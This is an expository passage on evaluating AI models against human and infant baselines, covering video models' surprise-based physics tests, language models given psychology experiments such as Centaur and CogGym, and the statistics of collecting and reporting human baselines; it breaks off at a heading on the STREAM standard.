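A video model can get its plausibility score from prediction error. It receives some frames, predicts what comes later and compares the prediction with the actual video. Researchers call the size of the error "surprise", and a larger error means lower plausibility. There are two ways to turn these scores into a result:

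- **Relative error** is the share of sets in which the impossible videos have a higher total plausibility than the possible ones.
- **Absolute error** is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible video, from anywhere in the test, gets a higher plausibility than a randomly chosen possible one.

Suppose a model's surprise is 1 for the possible version of a simple scene and 3 for the impossible version. For a cluttered scene, the values are 5 and 7. The relative error is zero because the impossible version of each scene produces more surprise than the possible one. But the possible cluttered video (5) produces more surprise than the impossible simple one (3). The model therefore gets one of the four pairings of a possible video with an impossible one wrong, so its absolute error is 25%.

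The gap between the two measures was large for the networks that Riochet and colleagues trained. On object permanence, one network had a relative error of 7% but an absolute error of 37% when an object appeared or vanished in plain view. When the change happened behind a screen, both errors were close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

The researchers also had 540 people rate the videos online, one at a time. People misjudged 18% of the object permanence videos when the change was visible and 30% when it was hidden. They misjudged 47% of the videos with hidden breaks in continuity, which is barely better than guessing.

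### V-JEPA

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA is the predecessor of V-JEPA2, the model that came close to human performance on Physion. Both models train by predicting features of the hidden parts of a video rather than pixels. V-JEPA learns these features during the same training, so they can leave out unpredictable detail.

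To measure surprise, the researchers give the model several frames, have it predict the features of the next ones, and add up the absolute differences between predicted and actual features. They repeat this throughout the video. The average surprise works best for comparing two matched videos, but the maximum works better for judging one video alone, because the average also depends on how complicated the scene is.

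V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated test, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that had to identify the impossible video in words, also did little better than untrained networks.

The untrained networks' scores help check whether the videos contain unintended cues. On IntPhys, the networks scored about 51%, close to chance, as expected if the possible and impossible videos are well matched. On GRASP's test of support, in which an object should fall once nothing holds it up, they averaged 58%, so those videos contain some cue that a network can use without training. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on the same test, far more than that cue can explain. On GRASP's tests of colour constancy,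 solidity and collisions, the smaller V-JEPA was not significantly better than the untrained networks.

On IntPhys, V-JEPA did at least as well as the online participants on all three principles. That standard was fairly low, since those participants made many errors.

Garrido and colleagues take their results as evidence against the need for "core knowledge", a set of innate systems for understanding objects that some psychologists think infants have. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video was right on more than 70% of pairs for every IntPhys principle. But training repeated those hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. A network can evidently learn these regularities without built-in concepts of objects, but infants may still learn them differently.

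### IntPhys 2

With IntPhys close to solved, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos. It keeps the sets of four but uses realistic scenes, hides objects for longer, and sometimes turns the camera away and back. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it, and rolling straight on is impossible only when the obstacle is there.

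| Observer | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not retested | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

The human figures come from a majority vote among three people per video, which cancels some individual mistakes. If each person is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A majority score of 96.4% would then mean that each person is right about 89% of the time. People's errors probably overlap, so one person's accuracy is likely between 89% and 96.4%.

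The models also had advantages. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The models that predict video also had the easier task of comparing matched videos, while people judged each video alone. Scores were still near 50%, which makes the gap between people and models convincing for the models of 2025, but newer models may do better.

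The cause of the gap is less clear. Many of these models process only 16 frames at a time, and an object may stay hidden for much of that window. A model could therefore fail because it has lost track of the object, even if it predicts visible objects well. Memory is unlikely to be the only problem for Gemini, which received whole videos.

Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos-4B as a pixel-prediction model because it predicts a compressed code designed for reconstructing images. It still scored 85% on IntPhys, so a good IntPhys score does not seem to require V-JEPA's kind of feature prediction, which complicates one of the earlier conclusions.

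### Where the surprise occurs

Prediction error can rise because an event is physically impossible or merely because it looks unusual. Matched videos reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the impossible video still contains an unusual visual change that the possible one lacks, such as an object suddenly disappearing.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a test with both kinds of change, in which objects in simulated scenes either abruptly changed colour or jumped instantly to random places. The model's surprise was consistently higher after the jump than in the unaltered scene. Comparing the jump with the colour change is more informative, because both are visually odd. Even this control depends on what counts as physics, since GRASP also treats a sudden colour change as a violation.

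In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the extra error appears where and when the impossible event occurs. They marked the patches of each video in which the possible and impossible versions of the object differ, then compared the error in those patches with the error over the whole picture.

Early in one V-JEPA model's training on video from infants' head cameras, the two scores gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The model's accuracy was then below 50% by either score, so much of the disagreement may be noise. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, though accuracy was still near chance.

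A second model, trained on head-camera video from three children, provides stronger evidence. On tests of continuity, it was right about 80% of the time when the researchers used the whole picture but only 54% when they used the marked patches, so most of its apparent success did not come from the impossible event. A larger V-JEPA trained on ordinary videos did better with the marked patches, scoring about 73%, compared with 68% for the whole picture.

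Local scores can mislead too. In one pair of videos, three models had more error at the marked patches in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because the object was moving in the possible video and absent from the impossible one, and a moving object is harder to predict than an empty background. They have not tested this explanation.

The model trained on the three children's video comes from *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). Xu and Cai describe its results on IntPhys 2 as limited. The model processed only about 470,000 clips in training, compared with 276 million for the larger V-JEPA, so its results don't show that seeing what infants see is not enough to learn physics. A fair test would give both models the same amount of training.

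### Expectations about other people's actions

Infants also have expectations about why people act. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, tests machines for these expectations, using animations in which simple shapes move as if pursuing goals. In one task, a shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. If the shape wanted that object, it should now go to the object's new location, but if it only wanted to reach the old location, it should go there again, even though the other object is now there.

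*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared the looking times of 11-month-olds who watched the animations with the prediction errors of neural networks. The infants expected the shapes to act towards objects rather than locations. They also expected the shapes to act efficiently, such as by taking a direct path when nothing was in the way. The networks did not reproduce this pattern.

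Hein and Diepold later tried a video transformer in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, and it matched the infants' responses more closely than the earlier networks had. Their analysis of its individual errors still found problems, so a closer match in average surprise does not establish that a model has the infants' expectations.

### Infants as a standard for machines

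A surprise test avoids two common sources of unfairness because it doesn't need instructions, which one side may misunderstand, or a readout fitted to labelled answers. Researchers still have to choose the frame rate and how much video to show the model before it predicts. On GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues chose the amount of video that gave each model its best score, so their results still involve some fitting to the test.

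The infant results are also coarse. In the 1985 study, each infant contributed at most three pairs of looking times, and the finding was a difference between group averages. Researchers can infer from such data that infants tend to look longer at one event, but not how often a typical infant would pick out the impossible one. There is therefore no infant score to compare with V-JEPA's 98%, and the human comparison on IntPhys used online participants, not infants. With so few responses per infant, researchers also cannot compare errors item by item, as they do with adults and distorted images.

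Riochet and colleagues point out that a system could do very well on their test, IntPhys, and still fail to connect what it has learned to language. Infants show a similar gap, looking longer at impossible events months before they search for hidden objects. Meltzoff and Moore (1998) describe two explanations. Infants may know about the hidden object but have trouble acting on that knowledge, or their longer looking may come from a simpler process. The same two explanations would be possible for a video model that does well on IntPhys but cannot use what it has learned for other tasks.

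## Giving psychology experiments to language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, which is usually a word or part of a word. Unlike an infant, a model trained on a vast amount of text can follow an experiment's written instructions and answer the questions. Researchers can therefore give it almost any experiment they can put into words and, with newer models, many that use pictures or video.

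Using published experiments also risks contamination, which means that test items, or publications about them, appear in a model's training data. A model may give the typical human answer to a famous experiment because its training data described the result.

### Preparation and task demands

People usually get instructions and some practice before an experiment. Andrew Lampinen showed how much this can matter in a study of nested grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the two nouns in between. An earlier comparison had found that language models handled deeply nested sentences worse than people did, but the people had been trained for the task, while the models received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave the models comparable context before the test, the earlier finding no longer held. Firestone's guidelines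 address this kind of unequal condition.

The form of a question can also hide a model's ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured each of four abilities in two ways, one of which made more task demands (challenges unrelated to the ability itself) than the other.

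| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities the model gives to listed answers |
| Resisting an intuitive answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and intuitive answers |
| Predicting a word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability directly |
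| Judging grammar | State which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. In the less demanding test, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the intuitive one.

For most of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the "demand gap" by converting a model's accuracies on the easier and harder tests to logits and subtracting the second from the first. Suppose a small model scores 60% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one, while a large model scores 80% and 60%. The gap is about 1.8 for the small model and 1.0 for the large one.

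The gap between the easier and harder tests generally shrank as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for digit patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick puzzles, and one family of models mostly did not show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the easier tests. A researcher who used only the harder tests might conclude that an ability appears only at a certain size when smaller models already have some of it.

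A less demanding test can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. A model that guesses at random will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it, so guessing accounts for part of the gap between choosing and writing. On the trick puzzles, small models gave slightly more probability to the right answer than to the intuitive one, but they gave much more to odd answers than to either, so this is hardly evidence of careful reasoning. The grammar results are more convincing because guessing would score 50% on both versions.

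The word and grammar items were public before the developers collected the models' training data. Hu and Frank consider this a minor concern because contamination should affect both tests alike. That is doubtful for word prediction, since a memorised passage would probably help most when the model receives it in its original form. But larger models generally memorise more, so memorisation should have widened the gap between the tests in larger models, and the study found that the gap was narrower. None of the 13 models had been further trained to follow instructions, so the gaps may differ in models that have.

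### Physical, causal and social judgements from pictures

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave picture-based experiments to five models that accept both images and text. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, and three were smaller open ones, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. The study, which a journal published in 2025, covered five tasks:

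- judging whether a real tower of two to four wooden blocks is stable
- judging how many blocks in a stack would fall without one particular block, and how responsible that block is for holding up the others
- judging whether a ball would have gone through a gate if another ball had not been there
- inferring from an astronaut's route which terrain is costly to cross and which packages are valuable
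- judging whether one character in a grid is helping or hindering another

The block towers were hard even for people. When 107 people were shown 100 photographs, they were right 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, and no other model did significantly better than chance.

The team also measured how closely the models' answers followed people's, using R², the share of variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for. The table lists the models whose answers had the strongest positive relation to people's.

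| Judgement | Closest model | Its R² with people | R² between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower is stable | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| Block is responsible | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Ball would have gone through | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 |
| Character is helping or hindering | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 |

In the last task, Claude 3 had a higher R² (0.066) than Otter, but its ratings tended to fall as people's rose. R² cannot be negative, so a reader who saw only that number would rank Claude 3 as the more human-like model.

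Some models' answers did not seem to depend on the content of the questions. When asked how responsible a block was, Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 for every picture, and the other two small models always answered 50.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also asked simple questions about each picture, and the answers help interpret the failures. GPT-4V and Claude 3 had trouble counting the boxes in the helping task, although there were never more than three. The characters help or hinder by moving boxes, so a model that cannot see the boxes properly may fail the task for reasons unrelated to social understanding.

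The answer format may have made the tasks harder. On the social tasks, GPT-4V could output only one token and Claude 3 at most six, so neither could work through the problem in writing. Small changes to the wording also affected the answers.

The researchers thought contamination was extremely unlikely, because the human answers were in separate data files that someone would have had to match to the pictures. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also argued that the tasks could not be solved from memory because they require higher-level reasoning, which assumes part of what the experiments were meant to test. The poor results are a better reason not to worry, since contamination would normally have improved them.

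Later work suggests that some of the trouble lies in how models connect vision to language. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested newer models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen 2.5 VL, on GRASP and IntPhys 2, two of the tests of impossible events. The models struggled to beat chance. The researchers also examined the models' internal features and found that the part that processes images often held useful information that the language part did not use. A model that answers wrongly may therefore still hold the relevant information.

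### Psych-101 and Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build one model that could predict human behaviour across many kinds of experiment. Their data set, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the payouts which is better. The team turned each person's session into text describing the task and each event, with the person's responses marked.

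They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, further on these texts. They kept its original parameters fixed, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only the new ones to predict only the marked responses. The resulting model, Centaur, therefore learned to predict people's choices, whether good or bad.

The researchers scored each prediction by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. A probability of 100% scores 0 and 50% scores 0.69, so lower scores are better. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

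| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (flying carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first test, Centaur's score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each choice that participants made a probability of 64%. The equivalent probabilities are 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models on all but one of the experiments compared.

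The results on the other tests are less impressive than the ranking suggests. Guessing equally among three options would score 1.10, so the specialised model that scored 0.98 was easy to beat. On logical reasoning, Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did, but still not well, since its score is equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of only 19%.

In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice with everything the participant had done so far as input. People often repeat themselves, so earlier choices can be a strong clue to the next one. In a stricter test, Binz and colleagues had the model complete sessions of a few tasks alone, with its own choices as the history. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

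In another experiment, participants predicted the moves of players in simple games. Like the people in the original study, Centaur was much better at predicting human players (64% correct) than artificial ones (35%).

### Human behaviour by non-human means

Centaur can match people on a published experiment and still behave very differently from them when the experiment changes. It had predicted people's performance on a digit-recall task better than the specialised model. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but when Bowers and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. When they asked it to respond within 1 millisecond, it could still give accurate answers.

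The digit result is strong evidence that Centaur lacks the human limit on short-term memory. The original experiment could not have shown this if its lists were about as long as people can manage. The 1-millisecond result is harder to interpret because a model that outputs text has no reaction time comparable to a person's. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer on choices about which Centaur was less certain, but that can be true even if nothing in the model corresponds to the time a person needs to see a stimulus and press a key.

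Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. They took the four tasks where it best matched people's choices and altered the text in three ways. In one version they removed the instructions but kept the description of events and choices. In another they replaced the instructions with a command to always answer "J". In the third they removed everything except the choices.

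Centaur did worse in all three versions than with the original text, so the missing information made some difference. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, whether it was given no instructions or the misleading order, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

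The version with only the choices supports the point about patterns well, because it leaves out all other information about the task. The other two versions are weaker evidence. The description of events often makes the task clear, for example by stating how many points each choice earned. The misleading instruction to always answer "J" is an odd test for a model trained to predict other people's choices. The text showed a participant who did not always answer "J", so a person asked to predict that participant's next choice would sensibly ignore the instruction too.

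The results show that beating a specialised model is a poor test of whether Centaur understands a task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore evaluated the behaviour Centaur generates as well as its predictions, because a simulated participant has to produce whole sessions.

Another objection would apply even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and that the main goal of cognitive science is explanatory theories. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions treating matching behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms.

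Marcel Binz, who led the work, largely accepts the point about explanation. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The team did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before its article ran.

Centaur's developers gave one example of how such a benchmark could help. In an experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. Centaur predicted their choices better than a simple rule that people follow the majority of experts. The researchers examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They revised the rule to allow for this, and it then predicted the choices as well as Centaur while remaining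 understandable to people. Centaur's predictions showed that the first rule had missed a predictable pattern, and they could do so even if Centaur does not work as people do.

### CogGym: one specification for people and models

A model's results on an experiment may depend on how a researcher turned that experiment into a prompt. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CogGym, a benchmark meant to standardise this step. It contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, with 91 in text, 82 with images and 85 with video. The experiments test commonsense reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what a speaker means or what another person knows.

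For each experiment, an AI agent drafts a specification that lists the instructions, stimuli, questions and permitted answers in a common format, the Experiment Markup Language. A researcher compares the draft with the original experiment and has the agent correct any differences. The process takes about an hour. The same specification generates both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models.

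The prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, and ran each one ten times on every trial. They measured model–human fit, which is how closely a model's responses track average human responses across items, as follows:

1. For a rating, average the model's ten answers to each item, and average the human answers to the same item.
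2. For a multiple-choice question, calculate the share of runs, and the share of people, that chose each option.
3. Correlate the model's numbers with the human numbers across the experiment, and square the result to get R².
4. Average R² across experiments. An experiment with several types of answer gets one R² for each type, and the average of these counts as its score.

| Observer | Text | Images | Video |
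|---|---|---|---|
| Human reliability reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |
| Centaur | 0.42 | not tested | not tested |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Random answers score above zero because a squared correlation cannot be negative. The smallest models in the study scored about 0.1 on text, hardly better than random.

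On CogGym, Centaur did worse than the Llama model of the same size, although its training was meant to make it more human-like. This counts against the claim that Centaur generalises to any experiment that can be put into words. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Llama model had been trained to follow instructions, whereas Centaur's only additional training was on Psych-101. CogGym also requires many ratings and does not give the model a participant's earlier choices.

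The human reference is the square of the Spearman–Brown reliability. This is the expected R² between the original averages and those of a second group of the same size. A perfect, noiseless model could do slightly better, with an R² of about 0.96 on text.

The video score needs particular caution. The human references cover only experiments with enough individual responses, and on 179 such experiments the best scores were 0.60 for text, 0.53 for images and 0.23 for video. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.43 on video in the full set and 0.23 on the 62 video experiments in the smaller set. If it completed all 85 video experiments, it must have averaged about 0.97 on the other 23, which is above the human reference of 0.92 and very unlikely. Some of its scores may be missing, or one of the two figures may be wrong. The 0.23 is the fairer score to compare with the human reference, since both come from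 nearly the same experiments.

### Size, date and rate of progress

Among the open models, larger ones fit the human data better, with a correlation of 0.81 between R² and the logarithm of model size for text. Once the researchers controlled for size, newer models were not significantly better on text or images, though they were slightly better on video. This analysis excludes the leading commercial models, whose fit may have improved for other reasons.

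An earlier summary of *CogGym* on a project member's website covered 320 experiments and 35 models. It described progress as largely stagnant, with most models scoring between 0.23 and 0.33. The later paper reports a clear upward trend, so the conclusion about progress evidently depends on which experiments and models the benchmark includes, or on how it calculates the scores.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that models have become more human-like much more slowly than they have improved at mathematics, coding and science questions. They suggest this is because developers can more easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is a reasonable explanation, but the rates are hard to compare. One scale measures the share of right answers and the other a squared correlation, and there is no natural way to convert points on one into points on the other. The benchmark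 also has no scores for models released after April 2026, so it does not show how human-like current models are.

### What a squared correlation leaves out

Suppose people rate someone's blame for four accidents at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. A model that answers 60, 65, 70 and 75 gets a perfect R² of 1, although it assigns three times as much blame as people do for the first accident. A model that answers 80, 60, 40 and 20 also gets 1, although it ranks the accidents in reverse order. Claude 3's ratings in the helping task show that reversed answers occur.

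R² can also overstate how well a model matches people on multiple-choice questions. Suppose 90% of people choose option A in one scenario and 60% choose it in another, while a model always chooses A. Its R² is 0.74, even though it does not distinguish the two scenarios.

All three examples make a model look more human than it is, so they don't weaken the finding that models fall short of the human reference. But they make a middling score such as 0.59 hard to interpret, because the score may combine good agreement on the order of the items with poor agreement on the ratings.

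CogGym has a second measure that would detect such errors. It compares the whole distribution of model and human answers to each item, with scores ranging from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference. On text, the best models scored 0.10, compared with 0.05 between groups of people and 0.28 for answers spread evenly over all the options. On video, the best score was 0.25, only a little better than the 0.29 for evenly spread answers.

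For this measure, the researchers asked models to estimate how a group of people would answer, because a model that answers repeatedly as a single participant varies too little. Claude Opus showed about 10% of the variation found among people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 38%. On text, Gemini typically differed from people by 0.29 when it answered as a participant and by 0.11 when it estimated the group's answers.

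Gemini evidently had information about the range of human opinion that its own answers did not show. As in Hu and Frank's experiments, the form of the question affected how much the test revealed. CogGym calculates R² from the answers a model gives as a participant, so it may underestimate how well the model can predict the average person.

### Other explanations for the gap

Poor human data or mistakes in converting the experiments could also produce low scores. To check, Wu and colleagues reran 15 experiments on CogGym with 521 new participants. The new participants' average answers matched the original averages with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. This is good evidence that the conversion preserved most of what the original experiments measured.

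It also suggests that the human reference of 0.93 is a little optimistic, since real reruns with new people agreed less closely than that. The gap between models and people varied a great deal as well:

| Experiment | New participants | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Bass (2022), video | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Sosa (2021), video | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Tsvilodub (2025), text | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Hu (2023), text | 0.99 | 0.93 |
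| Wu (2023), video | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants at least as well as the new participants did. The 15 were a random sample, but the researchers also describe excluding experiments that prove unreliable, so the average for the reruns may be somewhat too high.

Wu and colleagues argue that models do not differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments whose papers report accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also tended to match people more closely on experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (a correlation of 0.72).

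Eleven experiments are too few to settle the question. The margin of error on that correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference in accuracy. Gemini was also slightly less accurate than people on average, and models below human accuracy usually become more like people as they improve. The benchmark of distorted images showed the same pattern on sketches and silhouettes, but not on the image sets where the best models had surpassed people. To find out whether superhuman models become less human-like, researchers would need more tasks on which models clearly do better than people.

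Most of CogGym's other questions have no right answer, so a low score on them means only that a model differs from the people tested. In one experiment, participants see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judge whether 41 is likely to come from the same source. Only two of the 11 people thought so, perhaps because the others expected numbers in the teens and thirties. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the defensible grounds that all the numbers are odd.

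Other differences are plain mistakes by the models. In an experiment with objects hidden under a cloth, 28 of 29 people recognised a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run, and Claude Opus did so in nine of ten, because the draped outline looked like a table. Wu and colleagues picked these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common each kind of difference is.

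To look for contamination, the researchers gave models the materials of 175 text and image experiments, without names or results, and asked for the title of the paper each experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them (17%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 (10%) and Claude Opus 4.7 for five (3%). Coming closer to the right title on an experiment was not associated with a significantly better fit to its human data (correlations between 0.10 and 0.12).

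This makes a large effect of contamination unlikely, but a small one is still possible. All three correlations were positive, and the data are also consistent with a true value of about 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalling a title is also a crude test of exposure, because a model may have learned a paper's main finding, or even been trained on its data, without being able to name the paper. Contamination would normally make models look more like people, so it cannot easily explain why they fall short. It is a greater concern for experiments where a model's fit is close to the human reference, because the model could reach that score by recalling the published result instead of responding as people do.

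## How human baselines are collected and reported

A human baseline is the human result that researchers compare with a model's score, along with the method they used to obtain it. ImageNet's baseline was narrow because it was one person's error rate, Karpathy's, but the researchers described it well. Many later benchmarks include human data that nobody can check.

### What benchmark papers leave out

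*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

The way people are shown the questions can determine whether a model outscores them. Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and varied how people saw them. People were right 66.9% of the time when each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 scored above 66.9%, but only 6 scored above 81.0%.

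The number of answer choices had an even larger effect. On 192 of the questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when the researchers restored the original lists of up to five choices.

One of the ten tests, V\*, asks about small details in large photographs. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in the new experiment reached 60.6% even under the best conditions. Many of the details were probably too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such pictures, or stating that the display limited the human score.

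### Official answers that people do not give

A baseline also depends on which answers count as right. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked the official answers of nine text benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and what other people believe. They drew 30 items from each benchmark and recruited 117 people online, who completed 2,685 trials, or about ten per item. Participants set a slider from 0 to 100 for each possible answer, rather than picking one, and then rated their confidence.

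On average, people agreed with the official label on 69.7% of trials. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, but only 45% on whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. A model that matched every official label on the supportiveness test would get a perfect score and disagree with people more than half the time. For example, the official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

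Ying and colleagues argue that benchmarks of human-likeness should replace the single right answer with the full distribution of human ratings. Suppose ten people rate two remarks from 0 to 100. All ten give the first remark 50, while five give the second 0 and the other five give it 100. Both remarks average 50, but people see the first as middling and disagree sharply about the second. A model of human judgement should reproduce that difference, and comparing its output with a single label cannot show whether it does.

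People often reported high confidence in their middling ratings, so a 60 could mean "somewhat supportive" rather than "I don't know".

The 69.7% does not apply to benchmarks in general, because the researchers chose tests of mostly subjective judgements. Other questions, such as sums, have a right answer regardless of how many people get them wrong. People may also disagree because a question is badly worded, which says little about how they think. Ten people also give only a rough picture of the range of opinion. If seven of them choose an answer, the margin of error on that 70% is about 28 percentage points. Graded labels therefore require more people per item than checking the answer key does.

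### From a pilot study to a statistical comparison

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, set out a procedure for researchers who have no training in psychology. They demonstrated it on one-shot learning, the task of recognising a new category from a single example:

1. **Remove irrelevant differences.** The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so nobody had seen them before. Blurred reminders stayed on the screen because the study was not about memory.
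2. **Run a pilot.** A few people tried the task first. Their speed helped the team set the pay at roughly $15 an hour.
3. **Match the trials.** The team chose 200 trials for comparing people with the network. Among the trials people saw, 45% were easy and 45% were hard, and the rest checked whether they were paying attention.
4. **Recruit outsiders.** After quality checks, the team kept 134 people and had 50 responses per trial. Members of a research team should not take part, since they have their own ideas about how to do the task. The five people who relabelled ImageNet in 2020 would have failed this rule.
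5. **Report the uncertainty.** The team gave a 95% interval for each result and asked participants how demanding the task was.

| Trials | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, five examples of the category | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The network beat people on hard trials when it had five examples but did far worse when it had only one. Cowley and colleagues attribute the drop to how it handled unequal numbers of examples. It labelled each object by finding the most similar stored examples, and a category with one stored example can contribute at most one of those matches.

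The human intervals are suspiciously narrow, at about a quarter of a point either way for easy trials with five examples. The calculation probably treated every response as independent, although responses from the same person tend to be similar. The gaps in the table are large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but a small gap might not.

The paper reports intervals and no significance test. An invented example shows how a researcher could plan and run one. Suppose a model scores 80% on 400 questions, and the researcher wants to know whether it beats the average adult. In a pilot, people average 75%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between them. For *n* people, the margin of error on the human average is:

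margin = 1.96 × 12 / √*n*

With 20 people, the margin of error is 5.3 points, so the true human average could easily be 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs (2.8 × 12 / 5)², or about 46 people.

The researcher then gives the same 400 questions to 46 new people, who also average 75% with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12/√46, or 1.77 points, so the 5-point gap is 2.8 standard errors. A gap that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the model were no better than the average adult.

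This shows only that the model beats the average human score on these questions. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people beat the model, and one in ten scores above 90%. The model's score would also vary by about 4 points either way with a different set of 400 questions, and recruiting more people would not reduce that variation.

### What the STREAM standard requires

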